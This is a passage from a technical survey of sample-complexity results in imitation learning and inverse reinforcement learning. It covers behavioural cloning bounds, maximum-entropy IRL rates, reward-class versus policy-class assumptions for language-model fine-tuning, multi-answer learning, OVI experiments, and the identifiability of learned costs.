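The quadratic dependence on H comes from having separate actions to learn at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning that maximises the probability of the recorded actions over a finite policy class Π containing the expert's policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/m. (This distance is the sum of (√p − √q)² over trajectories, where p and q are their two probabilities.) If the expert is deterministic and the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and R, the excess cost is at most

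8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/m.

H enters only through R and |Π|. If the policy is the same at every step and there are A actions, ln |Π| is S ln A, so the excess is of order HS ln A/m when every step can cost up to 1. If the policy can vary from step to step, ln |Π| is H times larger and the excess is again quadratic in H.

The proof avoids compounding errors by measuring error over whole trajectories. For a deterministic expert, the probability that the learner and expert disagree somewhere along a trajectory is the same whichever policy generates it, so an error rate measured on the expert's trajectories also applies to the learner's.

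The table applies these rates to a problem with S = 100 states, H = 100 steps, A = 4 actions and a deterministic expert. It omits constants and all logarithmic factors except ln A.

| Method | Excess cost | Recordings for an excess of 1 | For an excess of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching recorded frequencies, transitions known | H√(S/m) | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Cloning, policy varies by step | SH²/m | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
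| MIMIC-MD, transitions known | SH^1.5/m | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cloning, same policy at every step | HS ln A/m | 14,000 | 140,000 |

A small cost class can still need far fewer demonstrations than a large policy class. On the 128 by 128 gridworld, ln |Π| is about 22,700 for deterministic policies. For an excess of a tenth of R, the cloning bound is about 1.8 million recordings, while Theorem 2 gives 100,000 if R replaces 1/(1 − γ). But the cloning bound grows as 1/ε and the Theorem 2 bound as 1/ε², so the cloning bound is smaller when the permitted excess is below about half a percent of R.

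### Counting practice separately

Methods that learn the transitions by practice need both recordings and practice steps, and they can need few of one but very many of the other. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions*, bound both for their algorithm, ILARL. They assume that the costs and the transition probabilities are linear in k known features. The bounds are of the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) recordings, the same form as Abbeel and Ng's bound, and k³/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴) steps of practice. With k = 64, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 6,400 recordings and about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ steps. Neither bound depends on the number of states.

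For episodes of fixed length, Viano and colleagues improve the bound on practice episodes to the order of k³H⁴/ε². *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives bounds for both demonstrations and practice that do not grow with the horizon. These bounds also tighten as the total reward becomes less variable, so a nearly deterministic system requires less of both.

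Asking the expert questions during practice is a third source of data. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, bound the number of questions at order H⁵R⁴ ln A · ln(|Q|/δ)/ε⁴, again without further logarithms. Q is a finite class of value functions that contains the expert's. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of a policy class, but it grows quickly with H and 1/ε.

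### Entropy and maximum likelihood

Under the bounds above for small linear cost classes, the excess cost generally shrinks as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/m for the squared error in the learned weights and for the divergence between the learner's and the expert's trajectories.

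They study episodes of fixed length, linear costs whose weight vector has bounded length, and an entropy bonus of strength β > 0. In cost form, the learner maximises the dual objective from the previous section, now with β and without discounting,

G(w) = min over π of [ w · μ(π) − βH(π) ] − w · μ̂_E

over the permitted weights, where H(π) is again the causal entropy. The learner then follows π_w, the policy that attains the inner minimum.

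To relate this to maximum likelihood, take the equations for the soft minimum from the previous section and include β. They give −β log π_w(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding this up along one recorded episode gives

−β Σₜ log π_w(aₜ | sₜ) = Σₜ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) − V₀ + luck.

V₀ is the inner minimum in G(w). The luck term sums, over the random start and all random transitions, the expected V at the next state minus the actual V. It is positive when the total V of the states reached is lower than expected. The first two terms on the right together average to −G(w) over the recordings. Maximising G is therefore the same as maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions whenever the luck term averages to zero. It does so with unlimited data, and with any amount of data if the start and the transitions are deterministic.

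With limited data and random transitions, the min-max learner and maximum likelihood can disagree. Suppose a main road always takes 3 minutes, and a shortcut takes 1 or 6 minutes with equal probability, or 3.5 on average. The driver takes each route twice in four recorded trips, and the shortcut takes 1 minute both times. The recorded average is 2 minutes, which is lower than any policy's expected time. The min-max learner therefore raises the weight on time to its limit and favours the main road as strongly as that limit allows. Maximum likelihood uses only the choices, and the driver chose each route twice, so it sets the weight to zero and takes each route half the time. If one of the two shortcut trips had taken 6 minutes, the recorded average would have been 3.25 minutes and both methods would have set the weight to zero.

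Maximum likelihood gives the more sensible answer here, but it is harder to compute because the luck term depends on w and makes the likelihood problem non-convex in general, whereas the min-max problem is convex.

The correspondence also turns any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities into a class of costs, by giving each policy p the cost −β log p(a | s). The soft value V is then zero in every state, so the luck term is zero even if the transitions are random. Min-max learning over these costs is exactly behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss.

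### The 1/m rate

The main theorem assumes that no two weight vectors in the class lead to the same behaviour. Then, for fixed β and large enough m, the squared error in the weights is at most of the order of d/m, plus a remainder that shrinks as 1/m². Errors count more in directions that affect behaviour more. The effective dimension d measures the variability of the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature of G. If the transitions are deterministic and the expert's policy is π_w for some w in the class, d equals βk.

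The second part bounds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) over the expert's trajectories, where p and q are the probabilities that the expert and the learner assign to each trajectory. The divergence is at most a constant times the smallest divergence that any cost in the class can achieve, plus a term of order d/(βm). In the deterministic case with the right class, it is therefore of order k/m. The bound does not require the expert to visit every state or the class to be right, but with a poor class, some divergence remains regardless of the amount of data.

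The rate comes from the curvature of G at its peak. Sampling error affects only G's last term, so it tilts the function by μ̂_E − μ_E, which is of order 1/√m. Because G is curved at its peak, the maximizing weights shift roughly in proportion to the tilt, so they are off by about 1/√m and their squared error is about 1/m. The resulting loss in the true G is also proportional to the square of the shift, and when the class is right it equals β times the KL divergence. Much of the proof consists of showing that the curvature cannot change too abruptly, so that this argument holds for a finite number of recordings.

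A matching lower bound shows that the rate for the weights cannot improve. No matter how small a region the true weights are known to lie in, every estimator has a squared error of at least a constant times βk/m for some weights in that region, with probability at least 1/2, once m is large enough. The constant in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the bound is useful for understanding the rate but not for estimating how many recordings are needed.

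When transitions are random, d can exceed βk, and the upper and lower bounds may no longer match. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood could close this gap. But the maximum likelihood problem is non-convex, so they leave open whether any method is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

### Why the older 1/√m rates still hold

Suppose the expert chooses between two actions with equal probability, and one of them costs 1 more than the other. With 100 recordings, the learner's estimate of the probability is typically off by 0.05. If the learner takes the higher-cost action too often, its excess cost is 0.05, while the KL divergence between the two policies is about 0.005. With 10,000 recordings, the excess cost is 0.005 and the divergence is 0.00005. A hundred times as much data reduces the divergence by a factor of 100 and the excess cost by a factor of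 10.

Foster and colleagues give the general relation. For an expert that may randomise, the excess cost is at most

√(6σ²D²) + a term of order R · D², up to logarithms,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance and σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices change its expected future cost. The KL divergence is never smaller than D², so a 1/m rate for it gives a 1/√m rate for the excess cost. They also prove that the dependence on σ² is unavoidable in general. A deterministic expert has σ = 0, which leaves only the second term, and this is how their cloning bound reaches 1/m. An expert that fits the entropy model gives every action a positive probability, so σ is normally above zero.

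Rajaraman and colleagues nevertheless bounded the excess at order SH² ln(m)/m for experts that randomise. Their bound averages over possible sets of recordings, so sets that make the learner better than the expert can offset the ones that make it worse. In the two-action example, the average excess is exactly zero, although almost every individual set leaves an error.

If the true cost is in the class, the entropy bonus can also raise the learner's excess cost by up to β times the largest difference in entropy between two policies. Shrinking β in proportion to 1/√m keeps the usual rate, and setting it to zero removes the increase, but the 1/m results require a fixed, positive β. The faster rate therefore helps someone who wants to predict the expert's routes or recover the weights, but it does not reduce the number of demonstrations needed to match the expert's cost.

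## Assuming a class of rewards or a class of expert policies

The guarantees for behavioural cloning rely on a small class of expert policies, while those for apprenticeship learning rely on a small class of costs. For driving, it's hard to judge which assumption is safer. The difference is much clearer when language models answer questions, because a question can have millions of correct answers and the learner needs only one.

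Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. An expert writes an answer y to each randomly drawn question x, and the learner must then answer new questions from the same source. The whole answer counts as one action, so the task has a single step. In the simplest version, the reward r(x, y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The cost is 1 − r, so the expected cost is the error rate. The learner sees the expert's answers but never any rewards. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers face this same problem in supervised fine-tuning, where a language model trains on written example answers.

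They compare two assumptions:

- Reward class: the true reward belongs to a known class R, and the expert's policy is arbitrary.
- Policy class: the expert's policy belongs to a known class Π, and the reward is arbitrary.

A reward class only has to describe what makes an answer correct, while a policy class has to describe how particular people write, including how they choose among equally good proofs and wordings. If a neural network with N 32-bit parameters computes the reward, the logarithm of the class size, log₂ |R|, is at most 32N, so it scales roughly with the number of parameters.

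### Why the reward assumption is weaker for an optimal expert

Any policy class can be turned into a reward class that is no larger. Each policy in Π defines a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy might give and 0 for all others. If a learner has an error rate of at most ε under the reward built from the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1 − ε it gives an answer that the expert might have given. If the expert is optimal, all such answers are optimal under the true reward, so the learner loses at most ε under that reward too.

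The conversion doesn't work in the other direction, because a small class of rewards can allow a very large class of expert policies. Suppose ten questions have three correct answers each. Even if the expert always chooses evenly among some of the correct answers, there are 7 possibilities per question and 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, policies for a single reward. If R contains only one reward, under which every answer is correct, the learner needs no data to answer correctly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no fixed number of demonstrations is enough to reproduce the expert's choices.

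The argument holds only if the expert is optimal. If an expert gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer otherwise, the constructed reward scores both as correct. A learner that always gives the wrong answer then gets a perfect score, while a cloned policy would be right 90 percent of the time.

A reward class also loses its advantage if each reward corresponds to just one policy, as it does in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because of the entropy bonus.

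### How maximum likelihood fails

The earlier rate of ln |Π|/m for cloning by maximum likelihood still holds for any optimal expert whose policy is in Π, even if the expert randomises. A learner with only a reward class must build a policy class from it before cloning, and Joshi and colleagues show that two natural ways of doing so can fail.

One way to define the policy class is to include every policy that is optimal for some reward in R. Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the reward r₀ only 0 is correct, and under r₀₁ both are. The true reward is r₀, so every demonstrated answer is 0, and both rewards fit the data. A maximum likelihood policy must answer 0 on the recorded questions, but its answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood. Since r₀₁ permits either answer, a policy that answers 0 on every recorded question and 1 on every new one is a maximum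 likelihood policy. If nearly every test question is new, its error rate is close to 100 percent.

For any number of demonstrations, this happens under some distribution of questions. Another maximum likelihood solution always answers 0 and is always correct, but its likelihood is no higher than that of the other solutions. A learner that knows the reward class can still choose it, because 0 is correct under both rewards. The learner doesn't need to know which reward is true, and couldn't determine that from the demonstrations.

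The other way is to keep one policy per reward, the one that chooses evenly among all the answers that reward accepts. This class is as small as R, but it may not contain the expert's policy. For example, a question might have 20 possible answers, of which the true reward accepts 11 and a second reward accepts 10. They have one answer in common, which the expert always gives. The even policy gives this answer with probability 1/11 for the true reward and 1/10 for the second. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the second policy, which is right only 10 percent of the time. More data strengthens this preference, since the likelihood ratio after m demonstrations is 1.1ᵐ. With longer lists of answers, the error rate can come as close to 100 percent as we like.

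These artificial examples show that a small reward class alone can't justify fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning fails in this way in practice.

### A learner that makes at most log |R| mistakes

The alternative is easiest to analyse as a sequence of rounds. In each round the learner receives a question, answers it and then sees the expert's answer. Nobody tells the learner whether its own answer was correct. We assume for now that the expert is always right.

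A simple rule discards every reward under which a demonstrated answer is incorrect, then gives the answer that is correct under the most remaining rewards. If some answer is correct under all of them, the rule chooses it and makes no mistake. Otherwise, the demonstration eliminates at least one reward. The rule therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes. This bound is useless when |R| is exponential in the number of parameters, and Joshi and colleagues construct classes for which the number of mistakes is proportional to |R|.

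Their improved rule gives every reward a weight, initially 1. The learner chooses the answer for which the accepting rewards have the largest total weight. After seeing the demonstration, it updates each reward r as follows:

| Expert's answer under r | Learner's answer under r | New weight of r |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Either | 0 |
| Correct | Correct | Unchanged |
| Correct | Wrong | Doubled |

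The last row is new. It gives more weight to rewards that the learner's answer failed to satisfy, although the learner doesn't know whether that answer was wrong.

To prove the bound, let a be the total weight of the rewards that accept only the expert's answer, b the weight of those that accept both answers, and c the weight of those that accept only the learner's. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so b + c ≥ a + b, and hence c ≥ a. The total weight after the update is

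2a + b ≤ a + b + c,

which is no more than the total before it. The total starts at |R| and so never exceeds |R|. The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which gives

2ᴹ ≤ |R|, or M ≤ log₂ |R|.

An example with eight rewards shows the effect of the doubling. Each round has a new question with two possible answers, and the expert always gives the second. Only the true reward rejects the first answer, and only one false reward, a different one each round, rejects the second. Under the majority rule the two answers always tie, so if ties go to the first answer, the learner makes seven mistakes. Under the weighted rule it makes only one, after which the true reward has a weight of 2. From then on, a weight of 2 counts against the first answer and a weight of 1 against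 the second, so the learner chooses the second.

### Imperfect experts and the link to 2007

To learn from a fixed set of m demonstrations, the learner runs through them once and stores the policy it used at each step. It answers each new question with one of these policies, chosen at random. If the expert is optimal, the error rate is at most

(16 ln |R| + 12 ln(2/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rewards and δ = 0.05, about 27,000 demonstrations are enough for an error rate of 1 percent. The number of possible answers doesn't matter, nor does the number of correct ones.

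When the expert makes mistakes, a single demonstration can't rule a reward out. The general update multiplies the weight of each reward by

(1 + η)^(learner's shortfall) · (1 − η)^(expert's shortfall),

where η is a step size and the shortfall is the amount by which an answer costs more than the best possible answer under that reward. Over any number of rounds, the learner's total shortfall under every reward is at most 1 + 2η times the expert's, plus ln |R|/η. A large η keeps the last term small but magnifies the expert's errors, so the best choice depends on how good the expert is. If the expert's average shortfall is at most Δ, the learner's excess cost over the expert is of the order of

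√(Δ ln |R|/m) + ln |R|/m.

For an optimal expert, only the second term remains, and the number of demonstrations grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for an arbitrary expert. In the example above, the bound for an excess of 1 percent rises from 27,000 demonstrations to 3.2 million for Δ = 0.1 and 32 million for Δ = 1.

The method is close to Syed and Schapire's, and Joshi and colleagues explain the correspondence. If each reward in R is treated as one feature, the true reward is a weight vector with a 1 in a single position, which lies in the simplex class, and the number of features is |R|. MWAL's multiplicative updates then apply to rewards, and its logarithmic dependence on the number of features becomes a dependence on ln |R|. Joshi and colleagues believe that the 2007 guarantee carries over with a rate of √(ln |R|/m). Their own method adds the faster rate for good experts and needs only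 one pass through the data, whereas MWAL evaluates each new policy on every feature.

The main obstacle in practice is computation. A direct implementation stores a weight for every reward, so its memory use grows exponentially with the number of parameters. It also has to find the best answer among all possible texts. Joshi and colleagues leave a workable version for language models as an open problem.

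The guarantee also depends on R containing the true reward. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends the mistake bound to infinite classes by replacing the logarithm with a dimension based on trees of questions and answers. For the case where no member of the class describes the correct answers exactly, it compares the learner's mistakes with the number of rounds in which the best member has the wrong set of correct answers. When the learner sees only demonstrations, the difference can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T, even for a class with three members. If the learner also finds out whether its own answers are correct, the difference grows no faster than about √T, and if it sees the full set of correct answers, a constant bound holds for the same three-member class.

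### Giving more than one answer

Developers often test a language model by letting it submit several answers and counting the best one. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of answers (not, as elsewhere, the number of features). Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that learning from an arbitrary expert to accuracy ε requires on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations in the worst case if the learner submits one answer, but that on the order of 1/ε is enough if it submits two or more.

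Their example has one question and two possible answers, a and b. Only one is correct, and the expert gives it with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that guesses is right half the time and falls 2ε short of the expert, so it has to find out which answer the expert favours. With ε = 0.01, the expert gives the correct answer 52 percent of the time, and even after 2,500 demonstrations, the 2-point difference from an even split is only two standard deviations. A learner allowed to give two answers can submit both and always be right, without any data.

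In larger problems the learner can't submit every plausible answer, so it has to choose among them. When rewards are 0 or 1, the algorithm keeps a weight on each reward, as before. It first picks the answer that satisfies rewards with the most total weight, then repeatedly adds the answer that gains the most weight from rewards not yet satisfied, until it has k answers. After the demonstration, it multiplies a reward's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the expert's answer satisfied it, and by 3/4 if only the learner's answers did. All other weights stay the same.

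These factors work because each of the k choices adds at least as much weight as the expert's answer would have added at that point. It follows that the rewards satisfied only by the learner have at least k times the weight of those satisfied only by the expert. Reducing the former by a quarter therefore pays for increasing the latter by a factor of 1 + k/4, and the total weight never grows. Now suppose the learner is wrong and the expert right in F rounds, and the reverse happens in G rounds. The final weight of the true reward is at most |R|, so

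F ln(1 + k/4) − G ln(4/3) ≤ ln |R|.

For k ≥ 2 the first logarithm is at least as large as the second, which gives

F − G ≤ ln |R| / ln(1 + k/4).

The learner makes at most this many more mistakes than the expert, no matter how many questions there are or how bad the expert is. For a million rewards, the limit is 34 mistakes with two answers, 11 with ten and 4 with a hundred. With one answer, the corresponding factors are 1 + η and 1 − η. On a logarithmic scale, the decrease is then larger than the increase, so every round in which the learner beats the expert loosens the bound on the other rounds.

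The factor ln k appears because the learner gets more information from a mistake when all k answers fail, so it can raise the weights more sharply. Joshi and colleagues found this improvement for optimal experts, and Chakraborty and Ma extend it to arbitrary ones. The part of the sample size that depends on the class is of order ln |R|/(ε ln k), so halving it requires squaring k.

This result assumes that the true reward is fixed before the learner sees the data. The worst-case gap used by Abbeel and Ng and by Syed and Schapire is stricter, because one policy must do as well as the expert under every reward in the class. The table gives the published upper bounds for a class of a million rewards, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and an arbitrary expert.

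| Number of answers | One reward, fixed in advance | Every reward in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 million | 32 million |
| 2 | 7,000 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 6,000 |

The stricter requirement keeps the 1/ε rate but can lose the benefit of ln k. An unlucky set of demonstrations could mislead the learner about any of the |R| rewards, so the chance of failure for each must be about δ/|R|. This adds a term of order ln |R|/ε that extra answers don't reduce. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the term is unavoidable when ε is small compared with 1/k and with the expert's shortfall. If the expert is optimal for every reward in the class, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the answer with the highest sum of rewards is optimal for every one of those rewards.

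The comparison favours the learner because it sets the best of the learner's k answers against a single answer from the expert. It is appropriate when a program can check the answers, as with code or formal proofs. When a person or an unreliable checker has to choose among the k answers, the learner loses some of this advantage, and the theory doesn't yet cover how much.

### Knowing the reward is not enough when the dynamics are unknown

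In a task with several steps, the learner must also know where its actions lead. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano and colleagues show that without this knowledge, even a reward class that contains only the true reward isn't enough to make learning efficient.

The task has two steps. An episode begins in one of X rare states, each with probability 4ε/X, and otherwise in a common state where the learner knows what to do. In every starting state, one action leads to a good end state with cost 0 and the other leads to a bad end state with cost 1. The learner knows these costs exactly, but it doesn't know which action leads where in the rare states, because an independent coin flip decided this for each one. The expert always acts correctly. In each of n episodes, the learner may act and may also ask the expert what to do.

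A single visit to a rare state settles the matter there, whether the learner asks the expert or tries an action. If it never visits the state, it has no information about the coin flip and chooses wrongly half the time on average. The probability that a particular rare state never comes up is (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ. Averaged over the coin flips, the excess cost is therefore at least

X · (4ε/X) · ½ · (1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ = 2ε(1 − 4ε/X)ⁿ.

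If n is less than X/(8ε), the last factor is greater than 1/2 and the excess is greater than ε. With 1,000 rare states and ε = 0.01, the learner needs at least 12,500 episodes, even though ln |R| is zero.

This doesn't contradict the 2004 and 2007 results, which assume the learner has the transition probabilities or a simulator. With either, the learner could use the known reward to solve the two-step task without demonstrations. The older bounds count only the recordings needed to learn about the expert, but here the environment is unknown. Joshi and colleagues, and Chakraborty and Ma, avoid the problem because their one-step tasks have no transitions to learn.

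Writing an answer word by word takes many steps, but its transitions are known too, because each new word is added to the text so far. Viano and colleagues note that their lower bound doesn't apply to this case.

### Rewards, values and policies

If the dynamics are unknown, the learner needs a class that carries some information about them. The expert's value function carries such information because it gives the expected future cost if the expert takes over after one action. In the two-step task, it shows directly which action leads to the good end state.

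The table shows when learning can be efficient in multi-step tasks with unknown dynamics. Learning is efficient if the amount of data it needs is at most polynomial in the number of steps H, 1/ε, ln(1/δ) and the logarithm of the class size.

| What the learner has | Class contains the true reward | Class contains the expert's value function | Class contains the expert's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
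| Recordings only | No | No | Yes, by cloning |
| Practice, with questions to the expert | No | Yes, by OVI, with an extra factor of ln A for A actions | Yes, by DAgger |

The value assumption can be much weaker than the policy assumption. In one example from Viano and colleagues, the agent sees n binary digits and has two equally good actions. The expert chooses between them by a complicated rule based on the digits. Because the choice doesn't affect the cost, a class of value functions with two parameters covers every such expert. Specifying a member of a policy class that covers them all takes at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits, more than a million for n = 20. But a value class can also be large. In the two-step task with coin flips, it needs at least 2^X members, one for each possible outcome of the flips, so the difficulty remains in the size of the class.

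A task with three states shows why recordings and a value class are not enough. At the start, two actions have equal value. The expert always takes the first, which ends the task safely. The second leads to a state where one action is free and the other costs 1. The expert would know which to choose there but never visits that state, so the recordings don't show which action is free. A learner that derives its policy from the value functions gives the two starting actions equal probability. It reaches the unvisited state half the time and, in at least one version of the task, chooses wrongly there at least half the time. Its excess cost is then at least 1/4, even with unlimited recordings. The learner could avoid this by cloning the expert's first action or by asking the expert once what to do in the unvisited state.

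Viano and colleagues prove a broader limit for learners that have only recordings. Any such learner can need on the order of X/ε recordings in a task with about X states, even when the value class has just two members.

### How OVI works

OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning) learns the policy for one time step at a time. In cost form, it does the following for each step h:

1. Follow the policies already learned for the earlier steps, record the states reached at step h, and ask the expert for an action in each.
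2. Start with a policy that gives every action equal probability.
3. Choose the value function in the class under which the current policy's actions look most costly compared with the expert's.
4. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(−η × its value), and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of K times, average the resulting policies, and move on to the next time step.

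The game is the one described earlier for matching values under the expert's policy. The states in which the learner must do well depend on its own policy, so they would normally change with every update. Learning one step at a time avoids this because the states at step h depend only on the earlier steps, whose policies no longer change. The recorded states and the expert's answers therefore remain valid throughout the K rounds.

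For H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor H⁵/ε⁴ in OVI's bound on questions to the expert is a billion. If the value class is convex, the dependence on accuracy improves to 1/ε². For other classes, the variant OVI+ reaches 1/ε² for questions, but its bound on practice still grows as 1/ε⁴. Another variant achieves 1/ε² for both, but it has to go through a finite list of value functions, which is impractical for neural networks.

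### Experiments with small networks

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard control tasks from the Gymnasium library: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. The expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The learners also had two hidden layers, with widths from 2 to 64, so the smaller ones probably could not represent the expert's policy.

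The main comparison used 50 random seeds. Behavioural cloning and SPOIL, a method that learns value functions from recordings alone, received 10 expert trajectories. DAgger and OVI had 10 rounds in which the expert labelled one of the learner's trajectories.

At the full width of 64, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Their performance fell as the networks shrank, while OVI had the best results across the range of widths and still performed well with 2 neurons per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially on the cart and the two-link arm. On those two tasks, the methods that learn values clearly beat those that copy actions. On the pendulum and the spacecraft, the two methods that query the expert did best. Learning values and querying the expert therefore both seem to matter for OVI, but not equally on every task.

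Unlike the version in the theorem, the tested version uses a single policy for all time steps and trains on a mixture of expert and learner trajectories, which improved its results. The tasks are small by current standards. The experiments support the idea that values can be easier to represent than actions, but they don't test the theorem's sample sizes.

A further test, on an artificial task with a very large number of optimal policies, shows that OVI's behaviour can differ from the expert's. OVI's excess cost fell much faster than DAgger's, but its trajectories stayed the same distance from the expert's, while DAgger's moved closer.

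OVI could also reduce the computation that the reward-class approach needs for question answering. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the algorithm of Joshi and colleagues has to find the best one. OVI chooses one token at a time, but it needs a class that contains the expert's value function for every partial answer, and an expert that can continue the learner's unfinished text. A larger language model can be this expert when it trains a smaller one, but Viano and colleagues leave tests on language models to future work.

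## What behaviour and what cost function come out

A guarantee about expected cost doesn't require the learner to behave like the expert, as OVI's results on the task with many optimal policies showed. It also doesn't cover the cost weights that most of these algorithms compute along the way.

### Policies with the same average

Suppose the expert drives at a steady 100 kilometres per hour and speed is the only feature. A mixed policy that drives at 60 in half of its episodes and at 140 in the other half has exactly the expert's feature expectations, although no single episode resembles the expert's driving. If the danger grows with the square of the speed, the true cost is not linear in this feature. The mean squared speed is 11,600 for the learner and 10,000 for the expert, so their feature expectations would no longer match if squared speed were added as a feature.

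| Output | What the guarantee covers | What a single episode looks like |
|---|---|---|
| List from the max-margin algorithm | For each cost in the l2 class, at least one policy on the list | The policy that a person picked |
| Mixture closest to the expert | The average over episodes | One listed policy from start to finish |
| MWAL's uniform mixture | The average over episodes | The policy from one of the T rounds |
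| LPAL's single policy | The average over episodes | Much the same each time, apart from chance in the environment and in a few choices |
| Maximum entropy policy | The average over episodes, if the match is exact | Any action can occur in any state |

Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in MWAL's mixture meets the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true weights. A user who wants a single policy therefore can't choose one arbitrarily.

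Syed and colleagues prefer stationary policies because they are simpler to describe and behave more naturally. Their conversion of a mixed policy into a stationary one preserves every expected cost, but the result can look less natural than the mixture. For example, a van might start at a random place on a ring road and follow a mixed policy that drives it clockwise all day or anticlockwise all day with equal probability. Both policies in the mixture visit every place equally often, so the converted policy chooses either direction with equal probability at every step, and the van wanders back and forth. The mixed and converted policies have the same occupancy measure, so their expected costs are equal under any cost function of the form c(s, a). If the state also included the van's last direction, the converted policy would keep the van going the way it started.

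LPAL's policy chooses actions at random in only a few states if the solver returns a corner of the feasible set. For S states and k features, the occupancy measure at a corner has at most S + k − 1 positive entries. A policy that visits every state has at least one positive entry per state, so it chooses at random in at most k − 1 states, or at most two when there are three features.

A maximum entropy policy gives even bad actions some probability, so it is better suited to predicting an expert than to driving a car. Always taking the most likely action removes the randomness, but the resulting policy generally no longer matches the expert's feature expectations.

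### Equal expected cost, different risk

Adding features can't capture everything, because an expected total ignores how costs combine within an episode. Suppose a trip has two legs, where the first loses 0 minutes or 1 with equal probability and the driver chooses whether to lose a minute on the second. An expert who wants to arrive punctually loses a minute on the second leg only when the first lost none, so every trip loses exactly 1 minute. A learner whose state does not include the result of the first leg can match the expert's occupancy measure by choosing at random on the second. It also loses 1 minute on average, but it loses none on a quarter of its trips and 2 on another quarter.

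In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) measure such differences by the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions of total reward. In the example, this distance is 0.5 minutes whatever probabilities the learner uses on the second leg. They prove that, even in a three-step task, the distance can be at least this large for every policy that depends only on the current state and time step.

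If the policy can also depend on the total reward so far, some policy always reproduces the expert's distribution of total reward exactly. Rounding each step's reward to a multiple of θ limits the number of totals the policy has to store, and adds at most Hθ over H steps to the distance between the policy's distribution and the expert's. If that distance is ε, their average total rewards over the worst 5 percent of episodes differ by at most 20ε. The two main algorithms for learning such a policy need to know the reward function, so they suit a designer who knows what the expert values but not how the expert treats risk.

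### The final weights are not the expert's cost

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights behind their learned driving styles generally make intuitive sense. For the middle-lane style, the lane weights, written as costs, are:

| Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.277 | −0.813 | 0.510 | 0.015 |

The demonstrator never left the middle lane, so the recording gives no evidence that the right lane is worse than the left, let alone that it deserves 33 times the penalty of driving off the road beside it. In both of the 2004 algorithms, the weights are proportional to the difference between the feature expectations of a mixture of the learner's earlier policies and those of the expert. Here the feature expectations are shares of time, so the five weights sum to zero. If the weights are on the same scale as the time shares, the mixture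 spent about 51 percent of its time in the right lane and almost none off the road.

These weights were enough to produce a policy that stays in the middle lane. If that lane were closed, a planner that reused them would probably drive off the road, unless the features for nearby cars outweighed the lane costs.

The weights also change from round to round. In the three-policy example, the projection algorithm first penalises lost time, then rewards it, then penalises it again. As the gap in feature expectations shrinks, its direction depends increasingly on sampling error.

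MWAL's last weights likewise depend on when the algorithm stops. Their average over all rounds is more informative, because it approximates the weights under which the expert is closest to optimal. In the three-policy example, these are (1/2, 1/2). A user still needs the mixture, because A and B have the same cost under these weights, and a planner given only the weights could choose A every time and lose a minute more than the expert.

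### When demonstrations identify a cost

An expert who follows the entropy model shows how much two roads differ in cost, while an expert who always takes the lower-cost road shows only which road that is. For example, with an entropy bonus of strength β = 1, a driver who takes the main road on 73 percent of trips and a toll bridge on 27 percent behaves as if the bridge cost 1 more, because log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. If β is unknown, the choices determine only the ratio of the cost difference to β.

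Longer tasks add a further ambiguity. Rearranging the soft-minimum equations gives

c(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ] − β log π_E(a | s).

Any function V of the state gives a cost for which the expert's policy π_E is optimal under the entropy model. If the cost can be any function of state and action, the expert's policy in one environment therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. Any two such costs differ by U(s) − γ E[U(s′)] for some function U, and adding this term is known as potential shaping. Over an infinite episode, the expected sum of these terms is the expected value of U at the start, which does not depend on the policy. The cost is also undetermined in states that no policy can reach.

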